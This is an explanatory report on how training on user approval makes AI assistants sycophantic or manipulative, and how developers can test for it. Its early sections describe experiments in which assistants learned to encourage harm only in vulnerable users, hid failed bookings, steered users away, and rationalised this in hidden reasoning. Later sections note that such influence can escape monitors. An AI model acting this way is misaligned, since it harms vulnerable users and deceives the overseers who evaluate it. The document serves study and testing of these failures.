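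When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It was about as harmful to gameable users as it was when they were far more common. In one case, it encouraged harmful behaviour in one user and discouraged it in another, though the two differed only in the character traits listed in the notes.

The word "gullible" might have given the assistant too strong a hint, so the researchers tried other cues, with half of the users gameable.

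- Without notes, the assistant relied on how users wrote about their problem, and it learned faster than before. When the difference in wording was subtle, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed with two turns.
- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the assistant learned to harm users who liked red and not those who liked blue.
- When the openings were identical, the assistant could learn who was gameable only from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with others.

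The colour result is especially awkward for testers, because no list of vulnerable groups would include people who like red.

In a forum post about *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. For example, a model can learn about Paris even though very little of its training text concerns Paris. Meta's reward model for hearts learned from a million messages. If 2% had come from gameable users, it would have had 20,000 examples of their preferences, and even 0.1% would have given it 1,000.

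### Why the best policy depends on the user

Suppose gameable users approve of 90% of harmful answers and 30% of honest ones, while other users approve of 10% of harmful answers and 70% of honest ones. The average approval rates for three policies are then as follows.

| Policy | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Approval from others (98%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 30% | 70% | 69.2% |
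| Harmful to everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

If the assistant can tell users apart, it earns the most approval by harming only the gameable ones, so training pushes it towards that policy. Average approval is 1.2 percentage points higher than under an honest policy, which a developer could easily mistake for a small general improvement.

In the idealised theory of training with a KL penalty, the best policy for each conversation depends only on the rewards in that conversation, so being rare does not protect gameable users. At an optimisation pressure β of 10, which corresponds to a KL penalty weight of 1/β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.6 multiplies the odds of a harmful answer to a gameable user by e^(10 × 0.6), or about 400. If 1% of answers to gameable users were harmful at the start, about 80% would be harmful after training, whether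 these users made up 2% of the total or 0.02%. But real training needs enough examples of gameable users to learn to answer them differently.

The assistant also needs enough evidence that the user is gameable. In this example, a harmful answer gains 0.6 in expected approval with a gameable user and loses 0.6 with anyone else, so it raises expected approval overall only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49. A cue that is ten times as common among gameable users raises the probability to 17%. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises it to 67%, which is high enough for the harmful answer to increase expected approval.

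Memory and personalisation supply these cues by carrying information from earlier conversations into the current one. They also have good uses, such as reminding the assistant that a user is in debt and needs more cautious advice. Williams and colleagues compare the harmful use of these cues to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, though no attacker planted this one.

An assistant is usually less able to target a subset of paid annotators, because it has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It has to use one policy for all of them, and in the example honesty then earns a clearly higher reward. Annotators who chat with the assistant are an exception, since their messages can reveal what they like.

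### Why the safeguards disappointed

The researchers first mixed publicly available safety data into every round of training. This reduced harm only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The safety examples presumably did not include notes about gullible users, so they could teach the assistant to behave well in general without changing how it treated those users.

The next safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the flagged conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

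In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to steer users away from booking, for example by suggesting other dates or destinations. The judge missed much of this, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. A traveller with a false confirmation will eventually discover the problem, but one who gives up on the trip may never learn that the tool failed.

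In therapy-style talk and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to be harmful. The researchers suggest in their post that it extrapolated from the conversations that remained. If a mildly encouraging answer is consistently rated above a neutral one, training can push the assistant further in that direction than any example it saw. If so, a developer would have to check which acceptable answers get higher ratings, as well as remove the unacceptable ones.

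Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark often barely changed, even when every user in training was gameable. The assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the starting model. Adding safety data made the therapy-style assistant score as much less sycophantic, but it remained harmful to gameable users.

The harmful behaviour carried over from the situations used in training to new kinds of problem within the same setting, and the assistant trained to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings. The benchmarks probably missed the harm because their prompts lacked the cues that triggered it. A language model judge could detect the more obvious harm in conversations like those used in training, but an outside auditor would not normally have such conversations.

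### What the assistant's reasoning reveals

Williams and colleagues also asked trained assistants to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, although the training had not included written reasoning. They focused on a therapy-style assistant trained with a user population that was 10% gameable. In its reasoning, the assistant almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often treated deceiving the user as acceptable for that supposed benefit. In rare cases it wrote openly about exploiting the user's vulnerability.

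In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. Only one of 20 responses advised him not to take it, and this was the only time in the analysis that the researchers saw reasoning lead the assistant away from harmful advice. They call reasoning that justifies such advice "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who come up with reasons for what they already want to do. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that this kind of rationalising increased during training in all five of their tasks.

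These traces are weak evidence that the assistant intended to manipulate anyone. Earlier research had found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The instructions also told the assistant to keep explaining why it wanted its goal until it reached the "root" of its motivation, so it was likely to produce some motive even if that motive had not affected the advice. The traces are better evidence that asking an assistant to think first will not reliably prevent the harm.

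### Whether the results apply to real assistants

The most obvious objection is that no real person gave any of the feedback. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with people and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, the reverse of what happened in human conversations. Simulated users and people also differed in how they influenced the models' later behaviour and responded to it, so simulated conversations may become less realistic as they go on.

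Williams and colleagues reply that their result holds even if only a small minority of users give feedback like that of the simulated ones. This is a good answer to doubts about the average user, but it does not show how large that minority is or whether an assistant could recognise those users among millions of real people.

*Who's in Charge?* reports that, in Claude's feedback data, conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs with the assistant's help had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much lower when users had acted on the assistant's guidance in ways that conflicted with their values, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. Users therefore seem able to penalize harm they notice, but they may give a thumbs-up when they don't notice it.

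Some users may also give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread incorrect information. Training on such feedback can harm other people rather than the users who gave it.

Real assistants usually learn from more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may weaken the effect. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, using it to choose the best of up to 32 drafts did not change the rate of such answers much. The preference model did not have the strong bias towards these answers that user ratings alone might suggest, but it did not protect users from them either.

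Nobody has run the full experiment on real users. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying the assistants would be expensive and raise ethical problems. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from platforms known to optimise user feedback, although this does not show that the optimisation caused the chatbots' behaviour.

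Model size affects this harm, but not always in the same direction. Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, 2026) then trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings, leaving out booking. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmful each model became towards them than towards the rest.

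In therapy-style conversations, larger models learned to target gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the harm gap). In advice and politics, larger models targeted them more (correlations of 0.81 and 0.72). Follow-up experiments traced the difference partly to the cues about the user. In the therapy setting, the assistant was told that it was a therapist and given an explicit description of the user's vulnerability, and larger models responded more cautiously. In the advice setting, the assistant had to infer from a user's writing that they wanted validation, and larger models were better at noticing and exploiting this.

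Safety training, not size alone, provided the protection in therapy-style talk. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest safety-trained ones. Several models showed no difference between the two groups of users at first but a large one later, so finding no difference before training gave little reassurance. A sycophancy benchmark predicted the harm well in the advice setting but not in therapy-style talk, and most other safety benchmarks predicted it in neither.

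The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used one that compares five answers to the same prompt, so a harmful answer has to appear among those five before training can reinforce it. The KTO procedure picks extremes from a whole batch of conversations, which makes a rare harmful answer more likely to be selected. The choice of method could therefore preserve some protection in safety-trained models, whereas Williams and colleagues had expected stronger training methods only to make manipulation more effective.

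These models are small and old, but newer ones can also exploit vulnerable users when given a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told 15 models, including recent GPT and Gemini models, to steer customers towards a particular option without the customers knowing. Fourteen did so, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to support the recommendation. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the option in at most 2.1% of replies. The researchers did not train any of these models on user approval, so the experiment shows that the ability is common, but not that such training would lead models to use it.

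### How many conversations to read

Suppose 2% of an assistant's conversations show the harm and a reviewer reads 150 at random. The chance that none of them shows it is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. If only 0.2% of conversations show the harm, a random sample of 150 will miss it 74% of the time, and the reviewer has to read about 1,500 to reduce that chance to 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number of conversations needed is 3 divided by the rate of harm.

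Real rates can be even lower. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a random sample of 150 conversations would have an 89% chance of including no such case, and a reviewer would need about 3,900 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily at the same rate.

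These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognises every harmful conversation and never raises a false alarm. If 0.2% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 1,500 contains about three of them. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would add about 15 false alarms, so someone would still have to read the flagged conversations.

A developer can also forecast rare failures from a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad answer, then studied how the highest probabilities grew with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related formula. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, then

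chance that at least one of n queries has a risk above τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, a sample of 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. In a test on 7,725 queries, estimates from 30% of them reliably forecast the rest. But the forecast depends on test queries that resemble those in real use. If the test leaves out users' memories, and those memories trigger the harm, the forecast will be too low.

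### Sampling by type of user

Suppose gameable users account for 2% of conversations and the assistant harms them in 10% of those, while treating everyone else well. Harm then occurs in 0.2% of all conversations, so a random sample needs about 1,500 conversations to have a 95% chance of including a harmful one. A sample drawn only from gameable users needs 29, because the chance that all 29 are harmless is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%.

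The developer doesn't need to identify these users perfectly. If only a quarter of the selected group are gameable, the rate in that group is 2.5%, and 119 conversations are enough. The developer can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of all conversations.

A simple way to start is to sort conversations by subject. In *Who's in Charge?*, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so a reviewer reading a random sample would spend much of their time where this potential was least common. Signs that a user is vulnerable also help, because the potential for disempowerment generally rose with vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

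The reviewer should see the same information about the user as the assistant did. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scored answers to health and financial questions on a seven-point safety scale. The answers averaged about 5 when the evaluation had no information about the user. When it took the user's circumstances into account, the average for highly vulnerable users fell to about 3. Williams and colleagues similarly found that their own judge did not count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it had evidence that the user was gullible.

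Different users may also face different kinds of harm. *Beyond Her* (2026) found this among people with different psychological profiles who used the same role-play companions. Treating all "vulnerable" users as one group could therefore hide a problem that affects only some of them.

A developer can test whether the assistant targets a group by sending it pairs of messages that differ in one sentence. Jiang and colleagues paired "Money is extremely tight for me right now" with a sentence saying that money was not an issue. They compared the two versions with and without a hidden sales goal, to separate targeting from a general increase in sales pressure. Across nine open models, the goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those without money worries, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said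 they understood little faced less exploitation than those who claimed some knowledge, so intuition is a poor way to choose which groups to test.

The developer of an assistant trained on approval could run the same pairs of prompts before and after training. One version of the kiosk question might end with "I always do what you tell me" and the other with "I will check this with my accountant". The answers can reasonably differ, since a dependent user may need a firmer warning. But the assistant is at fault if it does the rent calculation for the user who has an accountant and praises the dependent user's courage instead of doing the calculation.

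Pairs can test only the differences that someone thought of, and cues can be arbitrary, as with the red and blue users. Automatic detectors have the same limitation. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised exploitative sales pressure with 79% accuracy, compared with at most 62% for language models without such training. But the detectors did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data. A developer should therefore keep some random sampling and also read the conversations that earned the most approval during training, whoever the user was.

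Tests can also use the memories an assistant stores about real users, with suitable privacy protection. A reader of the researchers' forum post asked whether a developer could rerun safety tests for each user as the memory stored about that user changed. One of the researchers replied that periodic tests could be cheap enough and would probably detect some, but likely not all, of the harmful behaviour.

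## Testing an assistant for approval-seeking before release

Before release, a developer has no live users to observe, so it has to create situations in which an assistant might seek approval. Five kinds of test do this, and it makes sense to run the quickest first. A language model can answer hundreds of paired prompts in minutes, while comparing advice with what later happened to people can take months. Failing a quick test is reason enough to send the assistant back for more training, but an assistant that passes may still misbehave, because some do so only after many turns or only with certain users.

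### Paired prompts

In a paired test, the assistant answers two versions of the same question. The versions differ only in something that should not affect the answer, such as the user's stated view, their mood, or whether they wrote the work they want judged. The tester measures how much the answer changes.

An assistant can often agree with users without seeking their approval, so a test should ask each question again with the user's opinion reversed and check whether the answer changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a benchmark in which the user describes their background and beliefs, presents an argument about philosophy, politics or language processing, and asks which of two positions the assistant supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's opinion. An assistant that ignored the user and always chose the same position would still match half the users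 if their opinions were evenly split, and 70% of them if 70% held that position. Its answers would not change when the user's opinion was reversed.

Take 100 business plans like the one for the coffee kiosk, all of which an accountant has judged unsound. In the neutral version, the user asks for an opinion on "a plan". In the other, the user says that the plan is their own and that they have never been so excited. Suppose the assistant endorses 12 plans in the neutral version and 30 in the excited one, a shift of 18 percentage points. It moved from criticism to endorsement on 20 plans, moved the other way on 2, and kept its verdict on 78. The standard error of the shift is

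√(20 + 2 − (20 − 2)²/100) / 100 ≈ 4.3 percentage points

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9.5 to 26.5 points.

Assistants don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the tester should also send the neutral version twice. Suppose that between the two runs, the assistant switches from criticism to endorsement on 5 of 100 plans and from endorsement to criticism on 5 others. A tester who counted every changed verdict as sycophancy would include random changes like these. The net shift is a better measure because random changes tend to cancel out.

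*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, cites a finding that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. A tester should therefore write each pair in several ways and check that the shift does not depend on one phrasing.

### Separating adaptation from sycophancy

A good assistant adapts to its user. It may break bad news more gently to someone who has just lost a job, or explain the rent calculation in more detail to a beginner. Before the test, the developer should list which parts of an answer may change, such as tone, order and detail, and which must stay the same, such as the calculation, the verdict and the seriousness of the risks. The graders then score only the parts that must stay the same.

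The assistant's verdict should change when the user supplies evidence. To test this, the developer adds versions of each plan with facts that make it a good plan, such as forty tourist coaches stopping in the village every day. The table gives invented results for two assistants.

| Version of the prompt | Assistant A endorses | Assistant B endorses |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound plan, neutral user | 12% | 4% |
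| Unsound plan, excited owner | 30% | 4% |
| Sound plan, neutral user | 80% | 45% |
| Sound plan, excited owner | 84% | 30% |

When the user is neutral, assistant A endorses sound plans 68 percentage points more often than unsound ones, which is a justified response to the evidence. But it also endorses unsound plans 18 points more often when the user is excited, which is sycophancy. Assistant B shows no sycophancy on unsound plans, but it rejects 70% of sound plans when the user is excited.

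Sometimes the user's opinion is evidence. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a claim is false, and users like this one are twice as likely to believe the claim when it is true as when it is false. If the user believes the claim, the odds that it is false should fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The assistant should then be only 67% sure, but it should still call the claim false. Switching to the user's side would go further than the evidence warrants. Testers can avoid most of these borderline cases by using questions that the assistant reliably answers correctly when nobody has stated a view.

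### Pushback without new evidence

In a pushback test, the user objects to the assistant's first answer but gives no reason. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites an earlier experiment in which models asked only "are you sure?" changed 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

An assistant that changes its answer after pushback is sometimes correcting a mistake. The benchmark SycEval, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* also uses, separates "regressive" changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, from "progressive" changes in the other direction. Suppose an assistant answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. When users then object without giving an argument, it abandons 80 of its right answers and corrects 100 of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, even though it has abandoned a tenth of its right answers. The tester should report both kinds of change,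 because accuracy alone would not show the regressive ones.

An assistant may also give way under pressure because it never really knew the answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) sorted models' failures under pressure by whether the model was competent on the question. Models with similar overall failure rates failed for different reasons. A Llama model mostly lacked competence, a Qwen model was mostly sycophantic, and a GPT model was a mixture of the two. Better knowledge would therefore help the Llama model much more than the Qwen model. A simple check is to ask each question ten times without pressure, then count only the failures under pressure on questions the assistant got right at least nine times.

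That study used multiple-choice questions and general challenges that did not propose a wrong answer. Its researchers expect that a user who argues for a particular wrong answer might produce a different pattern. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* similarly criticizes existing benchmarks for fixing the number of turns, the content of the pushback and whether the user names an answer. A tester can vary these one at a time. It also helps to include a neutral follow-up, such as "please give your final answer", to measure how often the assistant changes its answer when nobody has objected.

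Reading an assistant's written reasoning is a poor substitute for comparing its answers with and without a user's suggestion, because the suggestion's influence may not appear in the reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a user suggests a verdict on a moral question. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned directly about the question without stating that the suggestion had influenced it more often than GPT-5.5 did, which made the influence harder to detect for a monitor that saw only the reasoning.

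Short tests have also become too easy for some recent models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried three kinds of short probe (opinion mirroring, retraction on pushback and acceptance of a false premise) and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 test conditions. It attributes this to the limits of the test. The same study did find failures when it tested for social sycophancy, which is excessive protection of the user's self-image. In a small preliminary sample of personal disputes where readers had blamed the writer, models prompted to reason step by step uncritically accepted the writer's framing half the time.

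*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses a social test that scores an assistant separately for validating the user's emotions and perspective, being indirect instead of giving clear guidance, and adopting the user's framing without question. Separate scores are useful because these behaviours call for different judgements. Validating a grieving person's feelings may be appropriate, but accepting a landlord's claim that "everyone in the village wants a kiosk" leaves the plan's main assumption unexamined.

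### Long conversations with simulated users

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. Of the sycophantic failures its graders cited, 94% overall and 99% of the most severe came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed nearly all of them.

Many earlier benchmarks followed a short or prearranged script, so a challenge might respond to a claim the assistant never made. *SPINE* (2026) instead generates each challenge from the assistant's previous reply, for up to 25 turns. Testers can measure the result by counting the turns before the assistant first changes its position and the total number of times it changes position, two simple measures used in *No Matter Who You Are*.

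For the kiosk, the simulated user could ask for a verdict in the first turn, then mention in later turns that the family is doubtful, that friends have already heard about the opening, and that the assistant is the only one who understands. None of this affects how many cups the kiosk must sell. The user asks for the verdict again at turns 10 and 20. The tester also needs a control conversation of the same length in which the user chats about coffee without applying pressure, because the assistant may lose track of its calculation in any long exchange.

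Testers should score every reply, because an assistant can encourage someone to sign a lease at turn 12 and sound sensible again by turn 20. OpenAI does this in its simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and reports the share of replies that comply with its policies. A developer should also calculate the share of conversations with at least one bad reply. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of failing, about 64% of conversations with 20 replies will contain a failure. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but an assistant scored as "95% safe" could still give bad replies to a large share of its users.

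*PRISM-X* found that simulated users can be sycophantic themselves. A simulated user that gives in at the first correction makes the assistant look firmer than it is, so someone should read a sample of transcripts to check that the simulated user kept up the pressure. OpenAI's simulated users, by contrast, are deliberately adversarial, so error rates in these tests do not represent average use, as OpenAI points out.

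OpenAI estimates how common a problem would be in ordinary use by replaying real conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes past conversations with an older model, replaces the last reply with one from the new model, and has a grader label the result. OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, whose rates of disallowed content were already known, and the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that estimates based on public chat datasets were still informative, so outsiders can do something similar.

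The replay covers only one new reply, so it cannot show how the new assistant would have steered the next twenty turns. OpenAI also considers traditional tests better for problems that are rare but severe. A developer therefore needs replayed conversations to estimate how often ordinary users encounter flattery, and simulated users to find out how severe it can get.

### Types of user, with memory on

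The next step is to repeat the earlier tests for different kinds of users, because standard benchmarks missed the harm to gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI has seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that they do so broadly.

Testers can measure the effect of memory by running each paired test in three versions: one with no memory, one with neutral facts such as the user's town and job, and one with notes that the user relies heavily on the assistant and responds well to praise. Suppose the shift towards endorsing an excited owner's plan is 5 points without memory, 6 with neutral facts and 19 with the notes about reliance and praise. The assistant is then reacting to the content of the notes, and testing only with memory off would have missed most of the problem. A note that the user likes encouragement can justify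 a warmer tone, but not a more favourable assessment of the plan.

The developer should run these tests in the finished product. Researchers usually test through the API, the interface that lets another program send messages to a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some held through the API and some through the ordinary chat interface, and found very different results between the two. A chat product can add its own instructions, stored memories and a choice between several models, so an assistant that shows no approval-seeking through the API may still show it to users.

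### Human answers and later outcomes

An endorsement rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a user's plan or side in a quarrel sometimes deserves endorsement. Comparing the rate with human answers to the same questions makes it much more informative. People endorsed 39% of the actions in Cheng and colleagues' requests for advice. According to Lee, the most agreeable model, one of Meta's Llama models, endorsed 94%, a difference of 55 percentage points.

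The choice of people matters because strangers on a forum may be harsher than a good adviser, and friends may be kinder. For business plans, the developer could collect verdicts from people who advise small firms and have graders compare them with the assistant's without knowing which is which.

A stricter test uses past cases with known outcomes. The developer collects several hundred business plans from a few years ago, gives the assistant only what the owners knew at the time, and checks whether the plans it endorsed did better than the ones it criticised. Luck tends to average out over that many plans. The developer can then reword each prompt so the owner sounds excited, and see whether the assistant becomes worse at picking the plans that survived. The cases should be obscure, because the assistant's training data may include the outcomes of well-known ones.

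### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) both report measurements of sycophancy.

| Company and date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations (lower is better) | GPT-4o 0.145, standard GPT-5 0.052, GPT-5 with reasoning 0.040 |
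| OpenAI, August 2025 | Prevalence in early A/B tests, standard GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Share of real conversations seeking personal guidance with sycophantic behaviour | 9% overall, 25% on relationships, 38% on spirituality |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | The same, by whether the user pushed back | 18% with pushback, 9% without |
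| Anthropic, April 2026 | Stress test on relationship guidance | Claude Opus 4.7 at half the rate of Opus 4.6 |

OpenAI's offline score for the standard model fell by 64%, close to the falls of 69% and 75% in live use, which is some evidence that the offline test measured the right thing. But OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary and gives only relative changes, so a fall of 69% could be from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the offline result would be more convincing if people or an unrelated grader had confirmed it. In the card's section on sycophancy, OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the reward and the test results.

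OpenAI has since shifted its attention to emotional harm. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Its sections on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment contain no sycophancy score like the one for GPT-5. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model could handle it well and still praise an unsound business plan to someone who is not in distress.

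Anthropic's study began with a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Anthropic kept one conversation per user, then used an automatic classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude often failed by agreeing that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or by helping users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

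The sycophancy rate was twice as high in conversations with pushback, but pushback may not have caused the difference. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of other conversations, and the assistant may be more sycophantic about relationships for other reasons, such as hearing only one side of the story. A controlled test isolates the effect of pushback by sending the assistant the same conversation with and without the objection.

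Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations containing the kinds of pushback it had seen, and used them in training Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. To stress-test the new models, it gave them parts of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as their own. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, which makes it harder for them to stop being sycophantic partway through. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved on other subjects.

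The halving therefore applies to selected, difficult conversations, and the rate in ordinary use may have changed by more or less. The conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so they over-represent people with strong reactions. Many things change between model versions, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed. It also acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

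More recent tests still find sycophancy. *FIGS* found in September 2026 that current models were often sycophantic under an ordinary system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Губайловский's Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that grew worse. These findings are compatible with the companies' improvements, since a model can improve in the situations its developer tests and still have difficulty with longer or more personal conversations.

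### How far to trust a language model as judge

Most of these tests use a language model to grade the answers, because people cannot read them all. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models as detectors of reward hacking. It combined eleven public datasets with 92,761 rows and tested the models on 5,021 written answers and records of agents at work. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The six models scored between 0.817 and 0.962.

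We can learn little about flattery from these results, because sycophancy appears only in the benchmark's multiple-choice part, and the researchers did not test the six detectors on that part. The only model they tested there was Qwen3.5-4B. Before any training, it scored 0.587 on a mixture of sycophancy and other behaviours, barely better than guessing. Training on multiple-choice examples raised its score on that part to 0.999 but left it at chance (0.492) on written answers. The trained detector had presumably learned the format of the questions, so its near-perfect score is not a reason to trust it on conversations.

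The written answers were also easier to judge than most conversations because many of the tasks stated the measure that the model could exploit. In one example, a letter of recommendation earned points for positive words, and the hack was to fill it with superlatives. A judge who reads that instruction knows what to look for. In ordinary conversation, the transcript doesn't mention the thumbs-up button, and the same superlatives might be sincere praise for a good candidate.

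A judge may also favour the answers that users favour, because it has usually been trained on people's preferences too. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's preference model favoured agreeable answers. Quan and colleagues cite evidence that language model judges also favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. The bias towards their own writing is a risk in Anthropic's study, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded other Claude models. Anthropic reduced this risk by checking a small subset of the grades by hand.

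A developer can test the judge before using it, for example by writing the same verdict on the kiosk in a warm tone and a plain one and checking that both get the same sycophancy score. Narrow questions also help because the answers depend less on the judge's taste, so "Does the answer state how many cups the kiosk must sell?" is safer than "Is this a good answer?"

The developer should then measure the judge's errors on conversations that people have labelled, and correct for them:

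true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 9% of conversations and detects 80% of the sycophantic ones. The true rate of sycophancy is about 10% if the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and about 5% if it wrongly flags 5%. Judges' false-alarm rates can differ much more than this. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest answers, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3% on the same benchmark.

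The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every model. If a new assistant flatters more subtly than the old one, the judge will miss more of the flattery, and the new assistant will appear to have improved. People should therefore label a fresh sample from each new version.

### Measuring overcorrection

An assistant can pass every test described so far by contradicting everyone. To measure this error, *FIGS* supplements its 390 sycophancy scenarios with 110 "calibrated validation" scenarios, in which the user deserves support and a cold or critical answer counts as a failure. With an ordinary system prompt, seven of the eight models failed at most 5.5% of these 110 scenarios.

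When the researchers then used a system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in all eight. But unwarranted coldness, measured across all 500 conversations, rose significantly in all but Moonshot's Kimi K3. About half of the new failures were severe. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed these failures and adopted the new prompt.

Anthropic used a classifier to measure willingness to push back, firmness under challenge, proportionate praise and frankness, but an assistant that argued with every user could do well on most of these. Anthropic reports that the rate of sycophancy halved, but gives no rate of unjustified disagreement to compare with it. One published example is reassuring, though. A user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Opus 4.7 answered that the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described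 anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

To measure overcorrection, the developer needs cases in which the user is right, such as sound plans from excited users, good poems shared by their authors, and objections to answers that really are wrong. The overcorrection rate is the share of these cases in which the assistant fails to endorse the plan, praise the poem or concede the error. The pushback test needs such cases most, because without them an assistant could get the best score by never changing its answer.

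Combining the two error rates into one score requires deciding what share of users' plans to treat as sound. With excited owners, assistant A in the earlier table wrongly endorsed 30% of unsound plans and wrongly rejected 16% of sound ones, while assistant B's rates were 4% and 70%. If half of users' plans are sound, A errs in 23% of cases and B in 37%. If only one plan in ten is sound, A errs in about 29% and B in about 11%. The two errors also differ in severity, since losing one's savings on a bad lease is usually worse than missing a good opportunity.

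Publishing separate rates for sycophancy and overcorrection is safer than publishing a single score. OpenAI already does this for refusals in the Astra card, which plots how safely a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. A developer could plot the two rates in the same way and set a maximum for each before testing begins.

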